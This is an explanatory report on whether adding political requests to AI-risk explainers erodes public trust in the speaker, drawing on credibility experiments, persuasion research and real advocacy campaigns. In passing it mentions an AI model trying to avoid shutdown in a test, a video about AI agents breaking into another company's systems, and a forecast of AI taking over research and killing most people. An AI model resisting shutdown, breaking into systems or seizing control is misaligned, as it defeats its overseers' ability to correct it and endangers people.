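# Does Pairing AI Risk Explanation with Political Advocacy Erode Public Trust?

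## What does the question mean, and how is trust measured?

Public communication about the risks of advanced AI often combines an explanation with a request. The explanation presents a catastrophe claim, which says that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity. Non-specialists encounter this claim in explainers, which are videos, articles, books and talks made for a general audience. The request, or call to action, asks that audience to act on the danger, such as by signing a petition or supporting a law. Makers of explainers disagree about whether including a call to action makes audiences trust them less, and climate scientists have had much the same argument for years.

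The question is whether adding a political request to an explanation of AI risk lowers trust in the person explaining. A researcher could test this with two versions of a video. Both spend ten minutes arguing, with the same footage and experts, that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control. One version then adds half a minute in which the presenter asks viewers to support a law requiring a licence to train the most powerful systems. The researcher shows each version to a random half of a large group and asks everyone the same questions about the presenter. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the extra half-minute. A poll that finds a campaigner unpopular can't measure this effect, because it doesn't show how people would have rated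 the same person without the request.

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with this design. Some American readers saw a few sentences by an invented Dr Wilson on the dangers of flu. Others saw the same sentences followed by a call for legislation, either to put up signs about hand washing or to require every American to get a yearly flu shot. The first version, the information-only condition, is the baseline.

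The facts in that experiment stayed the same word for word, which is hard to arrange. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a Dutch text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the advocating version, the professor urged readers to remove their tiles but also mentioned digging up his own, so readers who warmed to him may have been responding to the anecdote.

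### Four outcomes

An audience can change its mind about the speaker, the speaker's whole field, the danger, or whether to act, and researchers need a separate question for each. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring all four across two surveys of Americans. The surveys asked participants to rate the speaker on traits such as competence and honesty. They also asked how much participants trusted scientists working on the same subject to disclose their funding and report results without bias, and how strongly participants intended to take specific actions, such as using less energy. The closest measure of belief in the danger was a set of questions about how important it was for society to take the issue seriously. A similar survey about AI could ask directly how likely participants think a catastrophe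 is.

The answers need not all change in the same way. Suppose a viewer who dislikes regulation watches the longer version of the explainer. He rates the presenter as less fair because the ending sounded like lobbying. He also comes away more worried about AI than the shorter version would have left him, because he assumes nobody asks for a law without a reason. His opinion of AI researchers in general doesn't change, and he doesn't write to anyone. A researcher could judge the request for a law a mistake or a success, depending on whether she asked him only about the presenter or only about the danger.

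Different measures also gave different results in actual studies. Dutch readers rated the advocating professor slightly more credible, but van Sebille and colleagues found no general rise in the share who felt called to green their gardens. In the first of the two American surveys, readers saw activist scientists as slightly less competent but agreed with their comments about as much as before.

Another reason to ask separately about trust in the field is that a presenter's request for a law could also lower trust in other people who study AI. Those researchers would lose credibility because of a risk that only the presenter chose to take. A survey that measures only trust in the presenter will miss this effect, called spillover.

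### The credibility scale

Both Beall and colleagues and van Sebille and colleagues measured trust in the speaker with nine ratings, which descend from a longer scale that the communication researchers McCroskey and Teven published in 1999. The ratings fall into three groups:

- competence: expert, intelligent, competent
- integrity: honest, sincere, trustworthy
- goodwill: sensitive, concerned about society, caring about society

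Researchers usually average all nine into a single score for perceived credibility. That average can stand still while its parts move, as in these invented figures on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Explainer alone | Explainer plus request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrity | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Goodwill | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

After the request, these viewers think the presenter is kinder but less expert, although the bottom row shows no overall loss of trust. The drop in perceived expertise may matter more than the gain in perceived kindness when few of them can check the claim for themselves.

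*Source Credibility Measures*, the page on McCroskey's website that lists the original eighteen ratings, warns in capital letters against adding the three scores together, because they measure different things. Researchers who average the ratings anyway can cite Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of ratings rises and falls together across respondents. In the Dutch survey it was 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. A high alpha shows that people who find the professor expert also tend to find him honest, but a message can still affect some ratings more than others. In the Dutch survey, the two texts differed most on sensitivity, while five of the nine ratings, including expertise and trustworthiness, showed no significant difference.

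The scale's nine ratings also leave out objectivity, which a political request might damage. Cologna and colleagues (2022) measured it in *The Communication of Value Judgements and its Effects*. Their Swiss participants read one of two tweets by an invented Professor Keller. One tweet called higher carbon taxes an effective climate policy. The other argued that the agreed climate goals were too weak and urged the government to raise the tax. Average trustworthiness did not differ significantly, but readers of the second tweet thought Keller less objective. The difference was small and only just significant, so it would deserve little weight on its own. In an earlier survey by Cologna and others, advocacy also lowered a scientist's perceived objectivity but not perceived honesty.

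A smaller change in wording may matter for divisive topics. The 1999 scale included an item on whether the speaker "cares about me", while the nine-item version refers to care for society. A viewer can believe that a presenter cares about society but not about people like her.

### How large is a difference?

Beall and colleagues used an eight-point scale, van Sebille and colleagues a seven-point one, and Cologna and colleagues a six-point one in their first study, so a fall of 0.2 points means something different in each. Researchers therefore convert differences into an effect size, d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). For example, if viewers of the plain explainer give the presenter 5.2 on average, viewers of the version with the request give 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d is 0.2 divided by 1.0,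 or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the standard deviation were 2.0, the same gap would give a d of 0.1.

A d of 0.2 is hard to see in any one person. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the people who saw the plain explainer would rate the presenter above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. In Thürmer and colleagues' first survey, the difference was about this size. Perceived competence was 5.65 for the scientist who only communicated research and 5.44 for the activist, with a spread of roughly 1.45, which gives a d of 0.15.

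Whether a result counts as statistically significant is a separate matter from its size. Cologna and colleagues' first study found a difference in average trustworthiness of 0.13, nearly as large as the competence gap among Americans, and had to report no significant effect. The reason lies in the design. They split 367 people into two groups, and an experiment of that kind has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only when d reaches about 0.3. Thürmer and colleagues had 491 people rate both scientists, which removes much of the noise that comes from some people being generous raters and others harsh ones. So "no significant difference" can mean that a request is harmless, or that the study was too small to catch a modest harm. (Cologna and colleagues went on to run a larger second study, and again found no overall difference.)

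d also doesn't show how the change was distributed among viewers. An average fall of 0.2 points could mean that every viewer lowered their rating by 0.2 points, or that one in ten lowered it by 2 points and the rest didn't change theirs. The second pattern would be much more worrying for someone trying to build support across political camps.

### From facts to party politics

Asking for a law is one of several ways to go beyond the facts. The climate scientist Simon Donner, in *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, treats science and advocacy as two ends of a continuum. Judgements become less objective towards the advocacy end, where the speaker's worldview influences them more. They also become more uncertain because they depend on more models and more steps of reasoning. The professional risk grows too, since scientists and the public both expect science to be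 objective. Donner does not say where on the continuum scientists should be, and considers a position wrong only if others assign it to a scientist or the scientist adopts it without reflection.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. uses distinct roles rather than Donner's degrees. *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2007), the closing chapter of *The Honest Broker*, sets out four, which Pielke also describes in a later online introduction with the same title. The pure scientist does research and stays out of public decisions, though Pielke doubts that anyone really fits the description. The science arbiter answers questions that science can settle, such as whether a particular AI model tried to avoid shutdown in a test. The honest broker lays out the options, much as a travel website lists flights. For AI, these could include licensing, liability for developers,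 a pause, or no new law at all. The issue advocate narrows the options, often to one, as the presenter does by asking viewers to back a licensing law.

The honest broker is hard to place on Donner's line, because someone can discuss policy at length without recommending anything. Cologna and colleagues draw a finer distinction, between claims about how to reach a goal and judgements about which goals to pursue. Evidence can in principle count for or against the claim that licensing would lower the risk of losing control of AI, but no experiment can settle the judgement that we should accept slower progress in exchange for lower risk. The two are easy to confuse when the claim is about catastrophe. Hardly anyone favours extinction, so the goal seems beyond dispute, and the real disagreement, over how much to give up for a given reduction in risk, can go unstated.

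Some scientists doubt that a purely factual position exists. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2015), in *What should climate scientists advocate for?*, argues that every public statement in a politicised field inevitably advocates for some position, view or outcome, and that scientists should be open about the values behind theirs. On that view, the shorter explainer is also advocacy, at least for taking the danger seriously. The two versions can still be compared, but the comparison measures how further advocacy affects trust, not how leaving neutrality does. Pielke uses the harsher term "stealth issue advocacy" for experts who hide their advocacy behind a façade of science. A campaign group that left its favoured law out of a video only to appear neutral would fit that description.

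Activism and partisan expression go further than policy advocacy, which means publicly recommending a particular law or government action. Thürmer and colleagues distinguish advocates, who usually work through conventional institutions, from activists, who take direct public action, such as a march or a blockade, that onlookers may find more confrontational. Partisan expression means openly siding with a party, a candidate or a general political camp. Pielke accepts that scientists may do this like any other citizen, but warns that politics will overshadow science if scientific positions simply follow party lines.

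These forms of advocacy can't be ranked on a single scale. Endorsing a candidate is less disruptive than blocking a railway line, but it reveals more about which side the speaker is on. We therefore can't assume that evidence about arrests at protests applies to a polite request at the end of a video.

### Trust and trustworthiness

All the scales described so far measure what an audience thinks of a speaker, and the audience can be wrong. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2019) accepts that consumer rankings can help people decide what to trust, but only when a representative sample has judged a standardised product. Otherwise, she argues, polls are not evidence of trustworthiness. Surveys about public speakers can use a representative sample, but speakers are hardly standardised products.

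Trust ratings also reflect agreement with the speaker. In both of Cologna and colleagues' studies, people who already supported the policy the scientist recommended found the scientist much more trustworthy, however the scientist worded the recommendation. They had learned nothing extra about the scientist's honesty or skill. A presenter's ratings can likewise rise or fall with the audience's agreement, even if the presenter's reliability hasn't changed.

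A loss of trust is a harm only if the speaker deserved the trust. If a presenter has exaggerated the odds of catastrophe to collect signatures, and the request to sign makes viewers look again at the evidence, their lower trust ratings are a correction. But viewers lose a good source of information if they stop listening to a careful presenter because they dislike the law being advocated.

People may refuse to act on experts' advice without losing trust in their facts. Writing about COVID-19 in *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, the philosopher Matthew Bennett (2020) argues that following experts' recommendations takes a more demanding kind of trust than believing what they report. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett (2022) gives the example of a woman with breast cancer who accepts her doctor's account of the disease and the treatments without checking it elsewhere. The doctor then recommends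 surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, which would bring months of severe side effects just after she has divorced and gone back to work to support herself. She can believe every fact and still reasonably doubt the advice, because she suspects that the doctor has not understood what matters to her. To trust the advice, she needs a doctor who knows her values and advises accordingly, even if the doctor doesn't share them.

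Similarly, the viewer of the longer explainer may believe its account of the danger but refuse to support the licensing law because the presenter never mentioned its drawbacks for her. A survey would record low willingness to act, and perhaps a lower score for goodwill, even though her trust in the explanation is intact.

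## Which AI risk explainers make political demands, and why do their makers disagree?

The licensing law in the imaginary video is a modest demand. The political demands in real AI risk explainers range from none to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task.

### Explainers that recommend nothing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest rule against making political demands. Governments commissioned it after their 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It devotes eight pages to how people could lose control of AI systems and about fifty to ways of managing AI risks, but it "does not make specific policy recommendations". Its advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, endorses no regulatory approach.

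The rule has a precedent in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for the world's governments, describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The panel can estimate how a carbon tax would affect emissions, but it leaves governments to decide whether to impose one. Both bodies try to act as what Pielke calls honest brokers.

Forecasters can hold back in a similar way. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about AI systems that take over AI research, with two endings. In one, AI kills almost everybody with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, an oversight committee votes to slow the leading company down, and its researchers build safer systems. The team wrote that they hadn't aimed for any particular ending and hoped to "spark a broad conversation". In a footnote quoted in *SE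 Gyges' response to AI 2027*, they also denied mixing prediction with recommendation. Readers could still infer a recommendation, since the hopeful ending begins with the vote to slow down.

The team later made recommendations openly. In October 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, announced in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that AI 2027 had been "a descriptive forecast" and that its next big project would be "prescriptive". That project, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan seeks a deal between all major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

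Millions of people had read the first scenario, including Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Readers who look up its authors today will find a group that advocates an international deal. Publishing a forecast without a recommendation therefore separates it from advocacy only until readers learn what else the forecasters have written. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, offers its five AI scenarios as a separate document but points readers to the full study, which includes policy recommendations.

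### From a letter to a treaty

Some explainers ask for action without specifying a law. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* warns that superintelligence might threaten human survival and helps readers write to their representatives to support responsible regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* writes and sends the message for them.

*Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a 5 Calls guide to phoning Congress, backs a bill that would require AI companies to keep the means to shut down their models, report serious safety incidents and submit systems for testing before release. ControlAI, a British campaign group, contributed the text.

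ControlAI's main demand, a ban on superintelligence, is much larger. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the claim that top experts put the extinction risk from AI on a par with nuclear war. The next line proposes the ban as a way to prevent this. The claim and the proposal appear within 25 words, followed by a "take action" button. ControlAI's *How to Help* advises people who email politicians to follow the same order by making the case for the risks, proposing policies, and then demanding that the government put them into law.

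Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call for a treaty in their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, so no country could protect itself by stopping alone. In November, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computing power used to train AI, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to verify compliance. People would keep the AI applications they already had. MIRI's website combines policy advocacy, asking readers to contact their representatives about an international pause, with activism, asking them to pledge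 to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets the same two conditions. However, *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page that reproduces much of the declaration, collects signatures for a milder text about AI serving humanity.

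An earlier appeal, a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They would have been very unlikely to sign a call to prohibit what their own companies were trying to build.

MIRI's advertising campaign of November 2026 asks for a signature but names no law. Its website, *Do not accept*, lists "terms" to which AI companies have supposedly committed the public, such as "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone", and gives evidence under each. Visitors can sign a message telling the companies that they do not accept. According to *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (rcc, 2026), MIRI also planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. rcc complains that the film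 never explains why superintelligence would lead to extinction and leaves that argument to the website. If so, a cinema audience gets an appeal with hardly any explanation, and we can't learn much about how that audience will react from experiments that add a request to an otherwise unchanged explanation.

### Paying creators to explain

Few people watch the videos that campaign groups publish themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story from April 2026, reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. In its impact report for 2025, ControlAI (2026) counts 14 videos made with creators who together have more than 20 million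 subscribers.

Other groups have done the same. The Future of Life Institute started a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. Its application form lists planned spending of $100,000 a month. MIRI (2025) expected to produce less new content in 2026 and to help other people warn their own audiences.

Funders also run training programmes, some of which control what creators post more than others. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required them to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's effects on society. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a looser bootcamp in July 2026, part-funded by MIRI, where nearly 60 creators had to post one short video a day on any subject. One creator with over 1.3 million followers, who mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, made a video about OpenAI agents breaking into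 another company's systems. The reporter watched hundreds of the bootcamp's videos and saw none that argued against taking the danger from AI seriously, although an organiser said such videos would be welcome.

Paid collaborations change whose credibility is at stake. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, told the Post that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI is convinced of the opposite, and it paid to reach people who trust Green. If a sponsored video includes a political request and viewers resent it, the creator may lose more than the sponsor, whom most of them had never heard of. (Sponsored videos don't always contain a request, or even a catastrophe claim. Some discuss how fast AI is improving.)

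View counts can't show whether that has happened, and neither can ControlAI's other figures. More than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, but these totals leave out anyone who found the request off-putting.

### Why campaigners attach a request

Most campaigners who ask for political action think there is little time left. ControlAI warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that nobody knows how to control it. It describes an "awareness gap" among politicians and the public, and wants informed governments to pass a ban with public support behind them. On that schedule, public understanding helps little unless people act on it soon.

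Wilson also argues from history in *Effective AI Outreach*, claiming that governments acted on nuclear weapons and climate change because mass movements forced them to. He adds that AI companies won't slow down voluntarily while they compete with one another. But Wilson picks cases in which pressure seemed to work, and doesn't consider movements that failed or treaties that governments wanted for their own reasons.

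MIRI gives more weight to honesty. In its 2024 communications strategy, it accepted that its bluntness might get it "discounted or uninvited in the short term", but expected to keep a reputation as "straight shooters". A writer who believes that only a treaty can prevent extinction, but leaves this out to seem moderate, misleads readers about the writer's own views. That omission would come close to the stealth advocacy that Pielke criticises. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, suggests that silence about remedies can also be a sign of bias. He told the Post that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them.

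Campaigners also want to give frightened people something to do, though they rarely argue for this at length. On its action page, MIRI warns that the race to superintelligence is likely to end in human extinction, then almost immediately gives a list headed "What you can do". rcc says that in such appeals the viewer usually hears that something terrible is going to happen, feels bad about it, and then learns how to help stop it.

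The AI Futures Project had another reason, unrelated to persuasion, for combining explanation with advocacy in *AI 2040*. Writing a scenario alongside a recommendation helps find flaws in the recommendation. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group argues that many proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed.

### Why others keep the two apart

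The first argument for separating explanation from advocacy is that officials may stop inviting someone who always arrives with a demand. MIRI acknowledges this risk in its strategy. Yet ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries while asking for a ban, and it reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs later support its campaign. That share includes only lawmakers who agreed to meet, and ControlAI doesn't report how many refused. The AI Futures Project also testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, less than three months after publishing its plan.

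The *International AI Safety Report* depends on the participation of both governments and AI companies. China, India, the European Union and the United Kingdom all nominated people to its panel, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were among the companies that reviewed it. They probably wouldn't all take part in a report that told governments to stop those companies' research.

Another worry is that a political demand will make the danger look like one party's cause. Merve Hickok, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Post that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, in the Trump administration's case, to resist. The July bootcamp chose creators with a range of political views to avoid a polarising message. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored them, suspects that this approach limits the audience to people who already agree. CJ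 thinks a programme needs a moral argument to reach anyone else, perhaps telling the left that billionaires are evil, or the right that AI weakens traditional families.

A policy demand can also attract support from both left and right. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. ControlAI, which has helped people send over 195,000 messages in favour of a ban, calls its American work "strictly non-partisan". In the terms used earlier, these groups practise policy advocacy and avoid partisan expression. The declaration's signatures show that organised groups can agree on a demand, but they are weaker evidence of how ordinary Republicans or Democrats would rate a presenter who made it.

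Separation can also preserve a neutral source that people on all sides can cite. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources states near the top of its page on the *International AI Safety Report* that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. That neutrality doesn't bind the people who write the report. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs it, signed the 2023 extinction statement. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), he also praised the book that demands a treaty. The report includes a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views, but readers who know Bengio from those other statements may or may not make the same distinction.

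### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these reasons are predictions about audiences, which a survey or experiment could test. Others depend on ethics or on how governments behave.

| Reason | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time is short | Forecast and political strategy | Slower AI progress, or governments acting without public pressure |
| Speakers should say what they think follows | Ethical | An argument that speakers owe their audience less than this |
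| Plain speaking earns trust in the end | About audiences | Ratings that fall after a demand and stay low |
| Frightened people need something to do | About audiences | Viewers who hear a request doing no more than those who don't |
| Demands cost access | Strategic | Officials meeting advocates as readily as other experts |
| Demands divide the parties | About audiences | A request changing trust equally among left and right |
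| Everyone needs a neutral source | Strategic, but assumes something about readers | Opponents trusting a report just as much when it recommends a policy |

Evidence about audiences can't refute the honesty argument, but that argument supports less than campaigners sometimes think. A presenter can tell viewers "I favour a treaty" without asking them to sign anything, so even if honesty requires the disclosure, the call to action needs some other justification, such as urgency.

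MIRI's expectation about its reputation can be tested, but not easily, because it concerns what happens after the short term. The experiments described so far measured trust just after people had read a single message. To test MIRI's claim, researchers would have to question the same people again months later, preferably after they had heard from the speaker several more times.

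## Why might a call to action lower trust, and why might it raise it?

In one of the founding experiments on trust in speakers, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students at Yale short articles on four disputed topics and questioned them again four weeks later. They printed different names under the same article for different students. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led work on the atomic bomb, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Five days before reading the articles, 94 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1 per cent for Pravda.

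Straight after reading, the net shift towards the article's conclusion (opinions that moved towards it minus those that moved away) was 23 per cent when the article carried a reputable name, but only 6.6 per cent when it carried a disreputable one. The students scored about equally well on a factual quiz in both cases, so they had taken in what the disreputable sources wrote but did not accept it. Four weeks later the gap had closed, with net shifts of about 12 per cent for reputable sources and 14 per cent for disreputable ones, a pattern psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with its source, and so had lost their reason for rejecting it.

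These figures come from 61 students, who gave four answers each, and the results varied a good deal by topic. Oppenheimer won over a net 36 per cent of readers and Pravda a net zero, while a gossip columnist writing about the future of cinemas did slightly better than Fortune magazine. Every article had a name on it, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from Oppenheimer's prestige and how much from Pravda's lack of it.

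All the sources in Hovland and Weiss's experiment argued for a conclusion, so it showed how existing distrust hurts a speaker, but not whether a call to action would cause distrust. If it does, viewers might still come to accept the warning later, once they stop connecting it with the presenter. That seems less likely with someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, because Hovland and Weiss expected no recovery when the public associates a person so closely with a position that one brings the other to mind.

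Distrust of the presenter should most affect viewers who don't work through the argument themselves. Chaiken (1980) contrasts people who examine a message's reasoning in detail with people who go by cues such as the speaker's identity. Few viewers can check a claim about how AI systems might escape control. Video also tends to draw more attention to the speaker than print does, which helps a trusted presenter and hurts a distrusted one.

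### Guessing at the speaker's reasons

A call to action could lower trust by changing why viewers think the presenter gave the warning. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this kind of inference in 1978. In their experiment, described in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), participants read about a town in the American West whose main industry was polluting a river. Major changes to waste disposal might put the company in financial trouble, while gradual ones might permanently ruin the river. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

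Some participants learned that the lawyer used to represent environmental interests. They thought he was sincere but suspected that he knew only one side, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. Others learned that he was speaking to environmentalists and people who made their living from tourism. They thought he was insincere and suspected that he was telling his listeners what they wanted to hear, which is called a reporting bias. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive than it was when the lawyer had a background in industry or was addressing the company's workers.

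The two suspicions should lower different trust ratings. A viewer who thinks an AI campaigner has spent too long among other campaigners should rate him as less objective but no less honest, which is the pattern Cologna and others found for climate scientists who advocated. A viewer who thinks he is holding something back to win support for a law should rate him as less honest. More evidence in the video won't do much to reassure her, because she doesn't expect him to mention the evidence on the other side.

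The same reasoning can work in a speaker's favour. When a speaker's background and audience don't explain their position, listeners are more likely to conclude that the facts led them to it. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave the best-known demonstration in 1966. In their experiment, a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. Wood lists the experiment among nine studies in which speakers who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest and changed more minds.

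But the effect didn't always appear, and a speaker who says what everyone expects may not lose much. Wood cites an experiment by Koeske and Crano in which such a speaker was slightly less credible than one about whom the audience had no expectations, but just as persuasive.

By this logic, an engineer who leaves a well-paid job at an AI company to ask for a ban should gain credibility from the request, but only if the audience sees the sacrifice. When the head of an AI company calls for licensing, some viewers will think the law would slow the company down, and others will think it would keep smaller rivals out. Wood also suspected a limit to the benefit. People may not accept that facts could lead anyone to a position very far from their own, and may assume bias even in a speaker with no obvious reason for it. The claim that AI could kill everyone will be that far from many viewers' own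 positions.

### Recognising a pitch

People learn from experience how others try to influence them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) calls this persuasion knowledge and offers a theory of how consumers use it to judge both products and the people who sell them. One of its main ideas is that an action changes its meaning once someone recognises it as a tactic. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* give the example of Instagram posts, which followers read as tips from a friend until they found out about paid promotion. Similarly, a viewer who has enjoyed ten minutes of science may reinterpret all of it when the presenter asks for her signature. She may decide that he opened with a frightening example only to make her more likely to sign.

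A viewer may not think about an explainer's motives until it asks her to act. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether customers consider a salesperson's motives depends on how readily a motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. According to Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, salespeople who flattered customers before a purchase seemed less sincere to both the customers and onlookers. After the purchase, when the motive was less obvious, busy customers were less suspicious than onlookers. A viewer absorbed in an explainer is much like a busy customer, and a request at the end makes the motive hard to miss.

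Leaving out the call to action may not prevent suspicion, though. Florida State University (2007) described experiments with 102 sunglasses buyers, who were wary of flattery from sales clerks even after they had paid. Similarly, Beall and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only gave information, although they thought so more strongly when the scientist advocated a solution.

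Most studies of consumers find that persuasion knowledge makes people think less of what marketers do. But *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled many studies, found that results vary considerably. Some of the variation may come from the tactics marketers use. In four studies, Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* (2017) found that thinking about persuasion could make people see an advertiser as more credible if it used a tactic they respect.

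In research described in Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017), more than 400 consumers rated 20 sales tactics. They trusted promises to match a competitor's price and distrusted "limited time" offers. Kent Grayson, one of the researchers, suggests that people may trust price matching because they can check it. In a later experiment, some participants thought about why a company might choose a particular tactic before seeing its advertisement for headphones, while others thought only about what they wanted from headphones. When the advertisement quoted reviews by industry experts, the people who had thought about tactics liked it better than the others did. When it used paid actors, they did not like it better.

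Calls to action on AI can resemble either kind of tactic. A link to the full text of a bill lets viewers check what they would be supporting. A warning that only a few years remain sounds like a limited-time offer, even if it is true.

### Arguing back

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled 17 studies in which some participants were warned that someone was about to try to change their minds, and then received a message they were inclined to disagree with. The message persuaded them less than it persuaded participants who had not been warned (d = −0.38).

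Resistance was much stronger on topics with immediate consequences for the listener. Six of the experiments varied this, for example by telling students that their university would introduce a new exam either soon or several years later. The average d was −0.92 when the consequences were immediate and −0.01 when they were distant. Forewarned people still moved slightly towards the speaker's position in seven comparisons with people who had heard no message (d = 0.21), although that estimate is less certain.

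A request in the last half-minute of a video comes too late to forewarn its viewers. People in these studies seem to have resisted the message by rehearsing their own views and arguing against it, since the resistance disappeared when experimenters distracted them between the warning and the message. A viewer who learns about the petition only at the end has had no special reason to argue with the previous ten minutes. She will have one if the title mentions the petition, if she already knows the presenter as a campaigner, or when she watches the channel's next video. An experiment with a single video would miss most of that resistance.

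How strongly viewers resist may also depend on how the law would affect them. A ban on superintelligence may feel remote to a nurse but immediate to a programmer who works on AI.

Commands can provoke another kind of resistance. According to the theory of psychological reactance, which Jack Brehm published in 1966, people become angry when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose, and they try to restore it, for instance by rejecting the advice. Researchers usually test this by comparing forceful wording, such as "you must", with wording that leaves the choice open. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found a correlation of 0.20 between forceful wording and reactance, which corresponds to a d of about 0.4. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) The correlation between forceful wording and anger alone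 was 0.21, and the correlation between anger and persuasion was −0.23.

The combined effect is smaller than either correlation. If forceful wording reduced persuasion only by making people angry, its effect would be the product of the two correlations, about −0.05, or a d of −0.1. Even that may be too large, because people who disliked a message from the start are likely to be both angry and unconvinced. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 10,658 participants in health research and found broadly what the theory predicts, but with large differences between studies.

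Wood and Quinn's results also count somewhat against reactance as an explanation for why forewarned people resist persuasion. Participants resisted about as much when they were told only the topic and the speaker's position as when they were told that the speaker would try to persuade them. If they had resisted mainly because they resented the attempt, being told about it should have made them resist more.

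People can also resent a message and still learn from it. Earlier studies had suggested that messages about how widely scientists agree on climate change provoke reactance among conservatives. But when Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments on such messages, with 19,200 participants, they found a small positive effect on average on people's attitudes to climate change.

Telling viewers "you can write to your senator" about AI should therefore damage trust less than telling them "you must write to your senator". Polite wording won't help with viewers who object to the law itself, and some of them may come to doubt the danger because they object to it, a reaction known as solution aversion.

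### How a request could help

In meta-analyses published in 1997 and 2002, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that stated their conclusion persuaded slightly better than messages that left it to the audience. Messages that described the recommended action in more detail were also slightly more persuasive. When a message doesn't state its conclusion, some people draw none or the wrong one. For example, a viewer of a video on how AI could escape human control might decide to stop using chatbots, which would do little to reduce that danger.

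However, O'Keefe's results measure agreement with the message, not trust in the presenter. A viewer may come to support a licensing law they would never have thought of and still trust the presenter less for bringing it up.

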